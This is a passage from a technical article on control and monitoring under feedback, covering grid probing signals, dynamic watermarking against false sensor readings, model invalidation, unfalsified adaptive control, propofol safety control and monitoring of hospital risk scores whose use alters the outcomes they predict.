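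| 0 | never | 0 | none | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 1.6% | 42 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 | 167 | 14% | 42 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 15 | 155% | 42 | 9.0% |

The total cost of exposing the error is the same for every signal size, because a signal that costs ten times as much per step finds the error ten times as fast. Correcting the gain afterwards saves 0.19 per step, which recovers the cost of the test in about 220 steps. On cost alone, the engineer should use a strong signal and finish quickly, but this may be unacceptable because large deviations are more than five times as common during the test at $s=1$ (last column).

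These figures assume that the model is wrong and that the test compares it with the truth. If the model is right, the engineer has no alarm to use as a stopping point, and a permanent signal with $s=0.1$ keeps reducing performance slightly. BPA avoids this continuing loss by testing for a few hours on a few days of the year.

A signal's shape matters as well as its variance. A bell-shaped random signal with $s=0.1$ exceeds 0.2 in size about 5% of the time. One that jumps at random between $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ yields the same evidence and never exceeds 0.1. *Optimal Multisine Probing Signal Design for Power System Electromechanical Mode Estimation* uses a similar freedom to choose the waveform on a simulated Nordic grid. The accuracy of the estimated modes depends on the signal's power at each frequency, not on its exact waveform. The method fixes the required accuracy and searches for the signal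 that minimises a weighted sum of its variance and the disturbance it causes.

### Signals designed to tell models apart

A random signal tests for model errors of every kind. If the engineer has a short list of possible models, choosing inputs for which the models' predictions differ is more efficient. Statisticians developed this approach for laboratory experiments in the 1960s, and by the late 1980s control engineers were using *auxiliary signals* to detect faults in running systems.

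Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024), in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization*, choose the signal while the system runs. At each step, their algorithm updates the probability $P_i$ of each candidate model from the latest measurement. It then plans the next few inputs $\mathbf u$, applies the first and starts again. The plan minimises an upper bound on the chance of picking the wrong model:

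$$P(\text{error})\ \le\ \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{P_iP_j}\;B_{ij}(\mathbf u)$$

Here $B_{ij}$ measures how much the predictions of models $i$ and $j$ overlap. It is 1 if they predict the same thing and close to 0 if their predictions are far apart. For two bell curves of equal width whose averages differ by $d$ standard deviations, it is $e^{-d^2/8}$. Because of the factor $\sqrt{P_iP_j}$, models that the data have already made improbable have little influence on the algorithm.

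Noom and colleagues first tested this in simulation on a system without feedback, with five candidate models and heavy noise. The algorithm needed a median of 78 measurements to reach 98% probability for one model, compared with 119 for a signal planned entirely in advance. An older method that ignored the probabilities usually did not reach a result within the limit of 400 measurements, because it continued to use signals designed to separate all five models at once.

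In the second simulation, a feedback controller held the outputs near a constant target. The five candidate models were very similar, and the controller made them look even more alike, so the algorithm could not reliably identify the true model without an added signal. When a signal that never exceeded 1% of the target was added, the algorithm was almost certain of the true model after 400 steps, and the outputs stayed close to the target.

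This was a single simulated run, and the true model was among the candidates. Without it, the probabilities could still have converged on a wrong candidate, as the monopolist's beliefs did. The constant target also made the problem harder, since changes in the target would have acted as an outside signal.

### Secret signals and false sensor readings

So far we have assumed that the sensors report real measurements. Suppose instead that an attacker takes over the tank's thermometer and reports invented temperatures that behave just like normal ones. If the controller adds no signal of its own, the reports can fit the model perfectly while the real temperature drifts arbitrarily far.

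*Dynamic watermarking* defends against this. The controller adds a secret random test signal $e_t$ to each correction and checks whether the reported temperatures respond to it. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed an early version in 2009 to catch attackers who replay old recordings, and Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar later developed the general method.

Suppose the controller now knows the true model and again uses $u_t=-0.4x_t+e_t$, where $x_t$ is now the *reported* state. Honest reports follow $x_{t+1}=0.6x_t+e_t+w_t$. The attacker can imitate the $0.6x_t$ and the noise but has to leave out $e_t$, which is secret. The prediction error is then $w_t-e_t$ instead of $w_t$, so it is correlated with $e_t$. Each step provides $\tfrac12s^2$ nats of evidence against honest reporting. With $s=0.1$, a likelihood-ratio test raises the alarm after about 600 steps.

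For linear systems with a known model, Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that an attacker who passes their tests indefinitely can distort the readings only by an amount whose average power is zero. The guarantee fails if the attacker can read the commands sent to the actuator, because the signal is then no longer secret.

The alarm can also have causes other than an attacker. A broken valve that doesn't respond to the controller's commands would also remove $e_t$ from genuine readings. And if the model has the wrong value of $b$, prediction errors will be correlated with $e_t$ even when the valve works and the thermometer readings are genuine. An engineer needs other evidence, such as readings from a second thermometer, to decide which part to repair.

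### When the informative action is dangerous

Under BPA's plan, a test may start only if there is no sign of oscillations, several important pieces of equipment are working, and the damping of a north–south mode exceeds 9% or 5%, depending on whether the line between British Columbia and Alberta is in service. If a disturbance occurs while the probing signal is running, the operators stop the signal immediately.

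These rules exclude the conditions in which the 1996 model failed. Operators connected the Chief Joseph brake at 10:52 on the morning of the outage, when the damping of the north–south swing was 8.4%. By the afternoon, after the line that sagged near a tree had disconnected, the damping had fallen to about 3.5%. A test then would have been very informative, but the present rules would forbid it, and a 1,400 MW pulse might itself have started the collapse.

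Engineers can extrapolate from small tests in safe conditions only if the system responds in proportion to the signal. In 1996 the converters on the DC line reached their limits as the voltage fell, and the line, which had been carrying constant power, began to swing with the rest of the grid. A 20 MW test signal on a healthy grid does not bring the converters close to those limits. Trudnowski describes a similar problem with the stabilisers on generators, which stop adding damping when they reach their limits, often when damping matters most.

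In the tank example, the most informative action considered earlier was $u=1$ at $x=0$, which exposes the wrong model in about 15 trials. Suppose a safety rule forbids any test with more than a 1% chance of pushing the next state above 3. Under the wrong model, the chance is 0.4%, so the action appears to be allowed. The true chance is 2.3%, which breaks the rule, so an engineer can't rely on the model under test to judge whether the test is safe.

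A cautious engineer might instead assume only that $b$ is at most 2 and allow for the worst case. The average next state after an action $u$ at $x=0$ is $bu$, which must stay below about 0.67 to meet the limit, so $u$ can be at most 0.34. Exposing the wrong model then takes about 130 trials. As the data lower the upper bound on $b$, the engineer can take larger actions and learn more from each trial. But even if the engineer learns that $b$ is exactly 1, the largest permitted action is 0.67, so the effect of $u=1$ must still be extrapolated.

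Most of the remaining evidence about dangerous grid conditions comes from accidents. In its paper, NERC urges the industry to use every disturbance to check its models and to adopt rules for keeping the data. These records are valuable because no operator would be allowed to create such conditions for a test. But they are rare, and nobody chose the inputs, so several models may fit the same event, as they did in 1996.

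## An anaesthesia controller that discards contradicted models

After the 1996 blackout, more than one corrected model fitted the recordings. When several models fit the data, a controller can still act safely by obeying limits that hold under all of them, but those limits may be too strict for it to do its job. *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018) describes a system, tested on simulated surgical patients, that starts with a list of models and removes each one when the patient's measurements contradict it, which allows looser limits.

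Anaesthetists infuse propofol into a vein to make patients unconscious. A closed-loop system adjusts the infusion using an index of anaesthetic depth. The index falls as anaesthesia deepens, and the recommended range is 40 to 60. Propofol also lowers blood pressure, much more in some people than in others. The researchers had models of this effect on blood pressure from 10 at-risk patients, but before an infusion nobody knows which model, if any, describes a new patient.

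For each model, the researchers computed the safe states, those from which some infusion can still keep the fall in blood pressure below 50%. The drug already in the body goes on acting, so the system has to slow the infusion before the pressure reaches the limit. An ordinary controller sets the infusion while the patient's state is safe under every model on the list, and a safety controller takes over at the edge of that region.

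At each measurement, the system removes any model whose prediction is off by more than 17 percentage points, then recomputes the shared region from the models that remain. The test covered the nine patients for whom a model of sleep depth was also available. When the safety system used each patient's own model, all nine reached adequate anaesthesia under the 50% limit, though some did not under limits of 30% or 40%. When it kept every model on the list, most patients did not reach adequate anaesthesia, but all nine did when it removed contradicted models.

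The measurements don't have to identify the right model. Blood pressure records vary too little for that, but in two clinical examples the first few minutes of data were enough to remove the outlying models. If a sensor fails or nothing informative happens, the controller removes no models and the limits stay as strict as before.

### When a removal goes wrong

Each removal can loosen the limits, so removing the true model could endanger the patient. The study rules this out by assuming that the true model is on the list and that its error never exceeds 17 points. Neither assumption is certain for a new patient. The 17-point limit was the largest error among the same ten patients whose records produced the models. Even if an eleventh patient had an equally good model on the list, there would be about a 1 in 11 chance that this patient's largest error was the largest of all eleven. It would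 then exceed 17 points, and the system would remove the right model. A single faulty reading could also cause the system to remove the right model, so the researchers assume that outliers have already been removed. They present the work as a proof of concept.

The limits can also prevent the system from removing a wrong model. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a patient's pressure falls by 10% per unit of drug, while one model on the list predicts 20%. The 50% limit then allows 2.5 units. At that dose the model predicts a fall of 50% and the monitor shows about 25%, so the system removes the model and the allowance rises to 5 units. If the model instead predicts 15% per unit, the limit allows 3.3 units, and at that dose the model predicts a fall of 50% and the monitor shows about 33%. That gap of just under 17 points is too small to remove the model, so the system never gives the larger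 dose that would contradict it.

### Model invalidation

Engineers call the general method *model invalidation*. It comes from robust control, the design of controllers that tolerate modelling errors. A robust-control model combines a nominal model, a bound on its error and a bound on the noise. Data refute this combination when no error and noise within the bounds could have produced them. Smith and Doyle (1992) posed the test in this form in *Model Validation*. They call the usual name, "validation", misleading because an experiment can only invalidate a model.

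For a system like the tank, let the nominal coefficients be $a$ and $b$, let $\delta$ be a constant error in $a$, and let $e_t$ be the noise. Given a log of temperatures $y_t$ and corrections $u_t$, the test looks for numbers $\delta$ and $e_1,\dots,e_N$ such that, at every step,

$$y_{t+1}=(a+\delta)\,y_t+b\,u_t+e_t,\qquad |\delta|\le\Delta,\qquad |e_t|\le\varepsilon$$

This is a *feasibility problem*, which asks only whether a solution exists. Because $y_t$ and $u_t$ are known from the log, every condition is linear in the unknowns, and ordinary linear-programming software can solve the problem. *A time-domain approach to model validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) reduced a wider class of such tests to linear programs or other convex problems.

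Suppose $a=b=1$ and both bounds are 0.1. At $y=1$ with $u=-0.4$, the nominal model predicts 0.6. If the next reading is 0.78, noise can account for at most 0.1 of the excess, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.08. Later the same state and action lead to a reading of 0.45, which requires $\delta$ to be at most $-0.05$. Either reading alone is acceptable, but no single $\delta$ fits both, so together they refute the model. If the error could change from step to step, the two readings would not refute it, so the result depends on which kinds of error the engineer allows.

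Smith and Doyle warn that noise alone or model error alone can often explain a discrepancy, and that separating them may take many experiments. In the tank, readings near $y=0$ help because the term $\delta y$ vanishes there. Their method also finds the smallest error and noise that could explain the data. They suggest tracking this minimum while a controller runs, since a gradual rise may indicate wear and a sudden jump may indicate a failure.

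### A strip that never closes

Instead of testing one nominal model, an engineer can ask which pairs $(a,b)$ survive the data. Let the tank again have $a=b=1$ and the controller $u=-0.4y$, but with noise that never exceeds 0.1 in size. Each sample then leaves only the pairs with

$$|\,y_{t+1}-(a-0.4b)\,y_t\,|\le0.1$$

In the plane of possible values of $a$ and $b$, these pairs form a strip parallel to the line $a-0.4b=0.6$. For example, if the temperature falls from 1 to 0.64, $a-0.4b$ must lie between 0.54 and 0.74. If the temperature then falls to 0.334, the range narrows to between 0.54 and 0.68. Further samples can make the strip narrower but not shorter, because every sample gives a strip running in the same direction.

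The true model therefore survives, along with the self-confirming model that has $a=0.747$ and $b=0.368$. The model with $a=4.6$ and $b=10$ also survives, as does the one with $a=0.2$ and $b=-1$, under which every correction pushes the temperature the wrong way.

Now let the controller apply $u=1$ once at $y=0$, and suppose the next reading is 1.04. This leaves only values of $b$ between 0.94 and 1.14, and together with the strip it confines $a$ to between 0.92 and 1.13. The self-confirming model predicted 0.37, so one trial eliminates it. (Exposing it took about 15 trials earlier because the noise was much larger.)

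One advantage of this approach over fitting a single model is that feedback can't remove the true model from the surviving set, whereas it biased the regression on the steam vessel. The true model's prediction error is just the noise, which stays within its bound however the controller reacts.

The surviving set also shows which predictions the log doesn't constrain. Before the test action, $b$ can be any number, so the predicted temperature after $u=1$ at $y=0$ can be too. A safety rule that had to hold for every surviving model would forbid the action. A finite list of models, such as the propofol study's, may not reveal this uncertainty, because all its models might predict the same response to a dose that no patient has received.

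### Estimating the bound itself

Engineers rarely know the noise bound. If they set it too low, they will reject the true model, and if they set it too high, they will keep almost any model. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification* (Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan, 2025) compares two ways to get a bound from the data. It builds on 1990s work by Robert Kosut, who described the task as ordinary system identification with feasibility as the goal instead of optimality.

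The *optimistic* bound on the disturbance is the smallest one consistent with the log. The *pessimistic* bound is large enough to cover every disturbance sequence consistent with the log. Suppose the tank is known to follow $x_{t+1}=0.6x_t+w_t$ and its thermometer is accurate to within 0.02. Readings of 1 and then 0.64 suggest a disturbance $w$ of 0.04, but errors in the two readings could shift this estimate by up to 0.032. The true value therefore lies between 0.008, the optimistic bound, and 0.072, the pessimistic bound. If the thermometer's error had no limit, there would be no finite pessimistic bound.

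New data can only raise the optimistic bound, since a longer log is never easier to explain. The pessimistic bound can rise or fall. Hühnerbein and colleagues saw both bounds behave this way in a simulation of a pendulum on a moving cart. They fitted a linear model to the nonlinear system and treated the linearisation error as the disturbance. They drove the cart with a deliberately varied force, so the test does not show how the bounds would behave on a log from routine operation.

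Relying on the optimistic bound for safety is risky because it assumes the mildest explanation of what has happened. Even the pessimistic bound covers only disturbances that could have occurred while the log was being recorded, and a larger one may occur later.

### Testing controllers instead of models

An engineer who only needs a working controller could skip the model and test controllers directly. One reason to do so is that relying on a model can lead to a very bad choice of controller. In *Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers*, Wang and Safonov describe simulations of a scheme that picks the best-fitting model from a list and uses the controller designed for it. When no model on the list was close to the real plant, the scheme could discard a working controller and settle permanently on one that made the plant unstable.

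*The unfalsified control concept and learning* (Safonov and Tsao, 1997) proposed *unfalsified control*, which needs a set of candidate controllers, a performance requirement and a log, but no plant model. The method uses the log to reject each candidate that violates the requirement, and can do so before the candidate is connected to the plant. *Unfalsified Control Theory*, a reading list from Safonov's university, USC, includes design studies for a two-link robot arm and a missile autopilot.

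The test relies on the *fictitious reference signal*. This is the sequence of targets that would have led the candidate to take exactly the recorded actions, given the recorded measurements. If the candidate is $u=k(r-y)$, where $r$ is the target, solving for the target gives

$$\tilde r=y+\frac{u}{k}$$

In this example the tank has no noise, so $y_{t+1}=y_t+u_t$. It starts at 0, and the running controller has $k=0.4$ and a constant target of 1. The last two columns of the table show the fictitious targets for two controllers that have never run.

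| Step | Temperature $y$ | Correction $u$ | Target for $k=3$ | Target for $k=-0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.13 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.48 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.640 | 0.144 | 0.69 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.086 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.052 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

If the controller with $k=3$ had been running and an operator had asked for 0.13, then 0.48, then 0.69, the tank would have produced this same log. The log therefore records how that controller would have performed on those targets.

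Suppose the requirement is that, for any sequence of targets and up to any moment, the squared errors and squared corrections add up to at most twice the squared targets. The running controller meets it, since its ratio can't exceed about 1.81. For $k=3$, the first row of the log already violates it. The error and the target are both 0.133 and the correction is 0.4, so the ratio is $(0.133^2+0.4^2)/0.133^2=10$. Because the requirement covers all targets, this one failure is enough to reject $k=3$ using the log from $k=0.4$. The rejection is correct, because a gain of 3 would double every deviation at each step on this tank.

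### A destabilising controller that passes

The controller with $k=-0.2$ is also dangerous. Its corrections have the wrong sign, so every deviation grows by 20% per step. Yet its ratio on the same log peaks at 1.34 and then falls, so it would never be rejected, however long the log ran. The ratio falls because the corrections die out while the fictitious targets approach 1 and keep adding to the denominator.

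In *Unfalsified control of linear time-invariant systems*, Markovsky worked out a continuous-time version of this example and showed that the test may never reject a destabilising controller. The requirement covers every possible target sequence, but for a controller this simple, the log supplies only one.

Markovsky's remedy is to use the plant's structure. If the plant is linear and its behaviour doesn't change over time, engineers may shift, scale and add pieces of the log to construct responses that never occurred. Write each step of the tank's log as (temperature, correction, next temperature). The first two steps are $(0,\,0.4,\,0.4)$ and $(0.4,\,0.24,\,0.64)$. Multiplying the second by 2.5 and subtracting the first gives

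$$(1,\;0.6,\;1.6)-(0,\;0.4,\;0.4)=(1,\;0.2,\;1.2)$$

With a target of 0 and a temperature of 1, the controller with $k=-0.2$ would apply this same correction of 0.2. The temperature would then rise to 1.2, further from the target. The instability is therefore visible from two steps of another controller's log.

Markovsky's *Closed-loop data-driven simulation* turns this arithmetic into a general algorithm that constructs all the responses of the plant with the candidate connected. For noise-free data, the proof requires a controllable plant and a persistently exciting input. Here, changing the target from 0 to 1 supplied enough variation. If the target had stayed at 0, the log would have had the same gap as in the strip example, and no combination of logged steps could have produced the correction of 0.2 at temperature 1.

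### Switching until one works

Safonov's group defended the method differently, pointing out that a destabilising controller will be detectable from the log once the algorithm connects it. If the tank switches to $k=-0.2$ after the five steps in the table, with the real target still at 1, the ratio passes 2 after another 23 readings. By then the temperature is more than 4 degrees from its target.

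They call the property that makes this work *cost-detectability*. A score has it if, for whichever controller the algorithm finally keeps, the score stays bounded exactly when the data do not contradict the system's stability. A typical score is

$$V_i(t)=\max_{\tau\le t}\ \frac{\lVert u\rVert_\tau^2+\lVert\tilde r_i-y\rVert_\tau^2}{\lVert\tilde r_i\rVert_\tau^2+\alpha}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\tau^2$ adds up the squared signal until time $\tau$ and $\alpha$ is a small positive constant. Since the score is a maximum over time, it can never fall, and a controller can't erase a bad record.

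The algorithm uses *hysteresis switching*, meaning it leaves the current controller only when another one's score is lower by more than a fixed margin $\varepsilon$. Without the margin, it might switch endlessly between controllers with nearly equal scores. Wang and Safonov proved that if a finite list contains at least one stabilising controller, the switching eventually stops and the system is stable. Their proof requires no assumptions about the plant, but it restricts the form of the controllers.

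"Eventually" can mean a long time. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon, in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, simulated a plant that obeys $dy/dt=y+u$, so deviations grow without control. The list of candidate gains included 2, which stabilises the plant, and 0.5, which is too weak. The algorithm started with a gain of 2 and a target of $\sin t$, and could switch at most once every five seconds. It switched to 0.5 at the first opportunity and kept that gain for five seconds.

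The scores explain the choice. With the good gain running and start-up effects ignored, the good gain scores 5 and the bad gain only 2. For the bad gain, which is weak, the same recorded signals correspond to a much larger fictitious target, so its errors look small relative to that target.

When Dehghani and colleagues started the plant at 10 instead of 0, the bad gain stayed connected for 20 seconds and the control signal reached about 7,500. When they started it at 120, the bad gain stayed connected for 35 seconds and the signal reached 1.2 million. Allowing faster switching led to more mistakes but didn't always reduce the time on the bad gain. From a start at 0, though, the total time fell from 7 seconds when the algorithm could switch every second to 2.5 seconds when it could switch every tenth of a second. No single limit on the time or the number of switches holds for all starting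 points and switching intervals. These results are consistent with Wang and Safonov's theorem, which guarantees eventual stability but sets no fixed limit on the signals before then.

Jin, Siahaan and colleagues replied in *Improving the Transient Performance of Unfalsified Adaptive Control with Modified Hysteresis Algorithms* that the margin $\varepsilon$ was too small. They ran the same example, this time starting with the bad gain. The signals reached the thousands with a margin of 0.1 but stayed in the tens with a margin of 1. They also tried a rule that never switches away from a controller whose score is below a threshold. With a threshold of 4, the algorithm still went back to the bad gain, but with a threshold of 6 it switched once and stayed with the good one.

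These thresholds lie on either side of 5, the worst score the good gain can get when this plant starts from rest. An engineer who knew that number could choose a good threshold, but calculating it requires knowledge of the plant, and the method's main appeal was that it needed none. The bad gain also has to run for a while before its score is high enough for the algorithm to drop it.

### Checking a controller before connecting it

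The later paper *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data* (Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues, 2009) drops the claim to need no assumptions. It assumes that the plant is linear and that the present controller is known to stabilise it. These assumptions allow its tests to reject a destabilising replacement controller before anyone connects it.

The simplest version needs only a step in the target. Take the plant $dy/dt=y+u$ again and use the good gain, so that $u=r-2y$. With a target of $r=1$, the output settles at 1 and the control signal at $-1$. If the weak gain had produced these signals through $u=\tilde r-0.5y$, its target would have been $\tilde r=-1+0.5=-0.5$. This fictitious target has the opposite sign to the real one, which proves that the weak gain would destabilise the plant.

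To see why, consider signals that grow as $e^{st}$. For these, the ratio of the fictitious target to the real one is

$$\frac{\tilde r}{r}=\frac{s-0.5}{s+1}$$

The ratio is close to 1 for very fast growth and $-0.5$ for a constant signal, so it must cross zero in between, which it does at $s=0.5$. With the weak gain connected, a deviation could therefore grow as $e^{0.5t}$ while the target stayed at zero, so the system would be unstable.

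A positive result from the step test does not prove that the new controller is safe, so to prove it Dehghani and colleagues measure how the phase of this ratio changes with frequency. They need measurements only up to a finite frequency, which depends on how much the new controller differs from the old one, so a small change requires only a small experiment.

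## A hospital risk score that changes the outcomes it predicts

Hospitals use risk scores to decide which patients need extra treatment. If the treatment works, it prevents some of the events the score predicted, so the score looks wrong in the hospital's records.

Suppose a score gives a group of patients a 40% risk of a complication, which is correct for patients who receive only standard care. Clinicians see the score and give 80% of the group a drug that halves the risk. The complication rate is then 20% among treated patients and 40% among the others, or 24% overall. An auditor who compares this 24% with the predicted 40% will think that the score overestimates the risk. But if the hospital dropped the score and clinicians stopped giving the drug, the rate would return to 40%.

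Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how badly this can distort a common measure of accuracy, the *AUROC*. The AUROC is the probability that a random patient who has the event scored higher than a random patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. They took a published hospital model and changed the outcomes in its data as if clinicians had treated more of the patients it flagged. As this extra treatment became more frequent and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model's predictions stayed the same. It fell below 0.5 because treatment prevented events among high-scoring patients, so the remaining events were mainly in patients the model hadn't flagged. They first presented these results with Singh in *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025).

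A prediction can also help make itself true. If doctors withhold intensive treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients will die and the model will look accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call for evaluations to cover decisions and patient outcomes as well as predictive accuracy.

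### Looking only at untreated patients

The auditor could check the score against only the patients who received standard care. In the example their rate is 40%, as predicted. This works because the clinicians decided by the score alone, so these patients are typical of the group. Suppose instead that half the group has a risk of 60% and the other half 20%, and that clinicians can tell them apart by unrecorded signs. If they treat the sicker half, the patients left on standard care have a rate of 20%, and the correct score looks even less accurate than before.

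In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues worked out when data from untreated patients are enough to monitor such an algorithm. Their main example is TREWS, a system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock, a life-threatening complication of infection, under standard care. According to research they cite, TREWS reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. Whether clinicians used it depended on their earlier experience with it, so its influence on treatment will probably change over time.

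Their null hypothesis is that the risk under standard care, for patients with a given score, has not changed since monitoring began. Let $q$ be the score and $Y_t(0)$ the outcome that patient $t$ would have under standard care, whatever treatment the patient really received. The hypothesis is then

$$\Pr\big(Y_t(0)=1\mid \text{score}=q\big)=r(q)\quad\text{at all times } t$$

This is a *causal* hypothesis because it also covers treated patients, and nobody can observe what would have happened to them without treatment. The function $r$ is the score's *calibration curve*. It does not have to equal $q$, so a score that was wrong from the start still passes if it stays wrong in the same way.

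Feng and colleagues monitor the risk at each score because an overall error rate depends on which patients remain untreated. Suppose half the patients have a 10% risk and half have a 40% risk, and a simple classifier predicts "no complication" for all of them. If no one is treated, it is wrong for 25% of patients. Once clinicians treat 80% of the high-risk patients, it is wrong for only 15% of the untreated. If clinicians later lose trust in the model and treat fewer people, the error rate climbs back towards 25% and may set off a false alarm, even though the risks at each score have stayed at 10% and 40% throughout. In one of their simulations, a chart of overall errors among untreated patients raised far too many false alarms for this reason.

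A common correction weights each untreated patient by one over the probability of remaining untreated. Each untreated high-risk patient would then count five times, which restores the 25%. But hospitals rarely know these probabilities, and if clinicians treated 99% of high-risk patients, each untreated one would count 100 times.

### Two conditions that make this valid

Under *conditional exchangeability*, clinicians' choices among patients with the same score have no connection with what would happen to those patients under standard care. With $A_t$ for the treatment decision,

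$$Y_t(0)\perp A_t\mid \text{score}_t,\ \text{past data}$$

This condition holds when clinicians decide by the score alone, but fails when they use unrecorded signs to pick out the sicker half of patients. If they also consider blood pressure and the record includes it, the hospital can monitor the risk for each combination of score and blood pressure, and the condition only has to hold within each combination.

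The second condition, *time-constant selection bias*, allows for hidden information. It requires the gap between all patients and untreated patients to stay the same at each score:

$$\Pr\big(Y_t(0)=1\mid q\big)-\Pr\big(Y_t(0)=1\mid q,\ \text{untreated}\big)=h(q)$$

When clinicians treat the sicker half, this gap is 20 percentage points. If a new strain of infection adds 10 points to everyone's risk, the average risk rises from 40% to 50% and the untreated rate from 20% to 30%. The untreated rate still understates the average risk, but it rises by the same 10 points, which is enough for a test that only detects changes.

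Stable habits among clinicians don't guarantee this. If the new strain instead multiplies every risk by 1.25, the average again rises by 10 points, but the untreated rate rises by only 5. A change in habits can also completely hide a real change in risk. Suppose clinicians at first choose whom to treat at random, so the untreated rate is 40%. Then everyone's risk rises by 20 points, and at the same time clinicians begin to treat the sicker half. The untreated patients are now the healthier half, whose risk has risen to 40%, so the untreated rate hasn't changed.

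Feng and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which clinicians start to give weight to an unrecorded risk factor. Power fell by 30% when this coincided with the change in risk. They think this timing is unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model began to fail. But an event such as an epidemic could change both risks and habits at once.

The hospital can't confirm either condition from its records, since both concern what would have happened to treated patients if they had not been treated. Without these conditions, the records can at best put bounds on the risk.

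### A chart with moving limits

The test itself is a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, a standard tool of industrial quality control. Number the untreated patients in order, and let $Y_i$ be 1 if patient $i$ has the complication and 0 otherwise. Let $\hat r_i$ be the risk expected at that patient's score if nothing has changed. The simplest version of the chart is

$$C(t)=\max_{t'\le t}\left|\sum_{i=t'}^{t}(Y_i-\hat r_i)\right|$$

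Nobody knows when a change might have begun, so the chart adds up the differences from each possible starting patient $t'$ onward and keeps the largest total. The full version also weights the differences by the patient's risk score and other variables, to detect changes that affect only some patients. Feng and colleagues call the chart "score-based" after the statistical term for the slope of the log-likelihood, not the hospital's risk score.

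Suppose the untreated risk for patients with a score of 40% rises to 60%. Each untreated patient then adds an average of 0.2 to the total, with a standard deviation of 0.49. After 24 untreated patients, the total averages 4.8, which is twice its standard deviation. If clinicians treat 80% of patients with this score, the hospital has to admit 120 of them to get 24 untreated ones. If clinicians treat 98%, it has to admit 1,200.

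The chart raises an alarm when $C(t)$ exceeds a limit. The procedure recalculates this limit as patients arrive because the mix of untreated patients keeps changing. It takes the scores of the patients seen so far, simulates many sets of outcomes in which the risks have not changed, and draws a chart for each set. It then sets the limit so that the planned share of simulated charts crosses it. For example, if a 10% false-alarm probability is spread evenly over the monitoring period, 1% of the simulated charts cross the limit in each tenth of the period.

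The expected risks usually have to be estimated from data too. The procedure starts with a batch of patients for whom it assumes the model was still sound. It re-estimates $\hat r_i$ from earlier patients only, just as the sequential tests that re-estimate their rival model use only past data. Estimating the risks makes the false-alarm guarantee approximate, and in the simulations small starting batches produced too many false alarms.

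### Simulations and pandemic-era records

Feng and colleagues compared their chart with a Bayesian method and with a weighted chart of overall error, to which they gave the true treatment probabilities. They set the false-alarm rate at 10% and simulated low, medium and high clinician trust in the model. When the model went wrong mainly for patients with the highest predicted risk, their chart had much more power than the others at low and medium trust. At high trust, it did about as well as the Bayesian method, while the weighted chart had no power because almost no high-risk patients remained untreated. Trust made little difference when the model also went wrong for low-risk patients, since clinicians seldom treat them.

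They also tested a model that refits itself every ten patients. After a small change in risk, the model corrected itself quickly and alarms came much later, but after a large change it adapted too slowly to delay the alarm much.

To test on real data, they used the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They used data from January 2018 to May 2019 to train a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They counted patients as treated if they received at least two of a list of anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019 with a false-alarm rate of 20%. The new chart and the Bayesian method both raised an alarm in late 2020.

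The researchers give three possible causes: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery during the COVID-19 pandemic, and infection had affected many patients' health. The test can't distinguish between them. The change in drug practice might have altered only which patients remained untreated. If conditional exchangeability failed, that would produce an alarm without any change in risk, but the researchers assumed that it held.

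They also monitored a continually refitted version from October 2020, and neither method raised an alarm. The refitted version's AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still close to guessing. A well-calibrated model can still be nearly useless, since one that gave every patient the average risk would also pass this test.

### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compared several things a hospital could monitor. Their model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days, and clinicians can respond by booking a follow-up appointment. The study considers three checks, each with two sources of data, and they require different assumptions:

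| What the hospital checks | Hospital randomises follow-up | Clinicians choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of positive and negative predictions | Every patient has some chance of each option | The same, and no hidden confounding |
| The same accuracy within chosen subgroups | Every patient has some chance of each option | The same, and no hidden confounding |
| Whether predictions are too extreme in any subgroup | None | No hidden confounding |

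When clinicians choose, the first two checks also require a preliminary study of how they respond to the model.

The researchers simulated 12 kinds of change, in which true risks moved by 10 or 20 percentage points after the first 500 patients. A check that ignored the effect of treatment was fastest when the change affected everyone, but only because its accuracy figures had already dropped when the model went into use. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the checks that allowed for treatment, the one for extreme predictions consistently had the most statistical power. Clinicians gave fewer patients follow-up appointments than the randomised scheme did, so randomising sped up detection of changes affecting patients with an appointment and slowed detection of changes affecting those without one.

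The study concludes that checking for extreme predictions, without randomising, is a reasonable strategy for this model. The simulations favour that strategy because every simulated change moved risks away from the extremes, which is the kind of error the check is meant to detect, and because the simulated clinicians used only recorded information. A hospital whose clinicians know things that aren't in the record would have a stronger reason to randomise.

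### Refitting on outcomes that treatment has changed

Hospitals also need to update their scores. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed what happens when a hospital replaces its score with a new one fitted to data collected under the old one. Suppose a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take patients off it. A new score fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions will underestimate the drug's danger.

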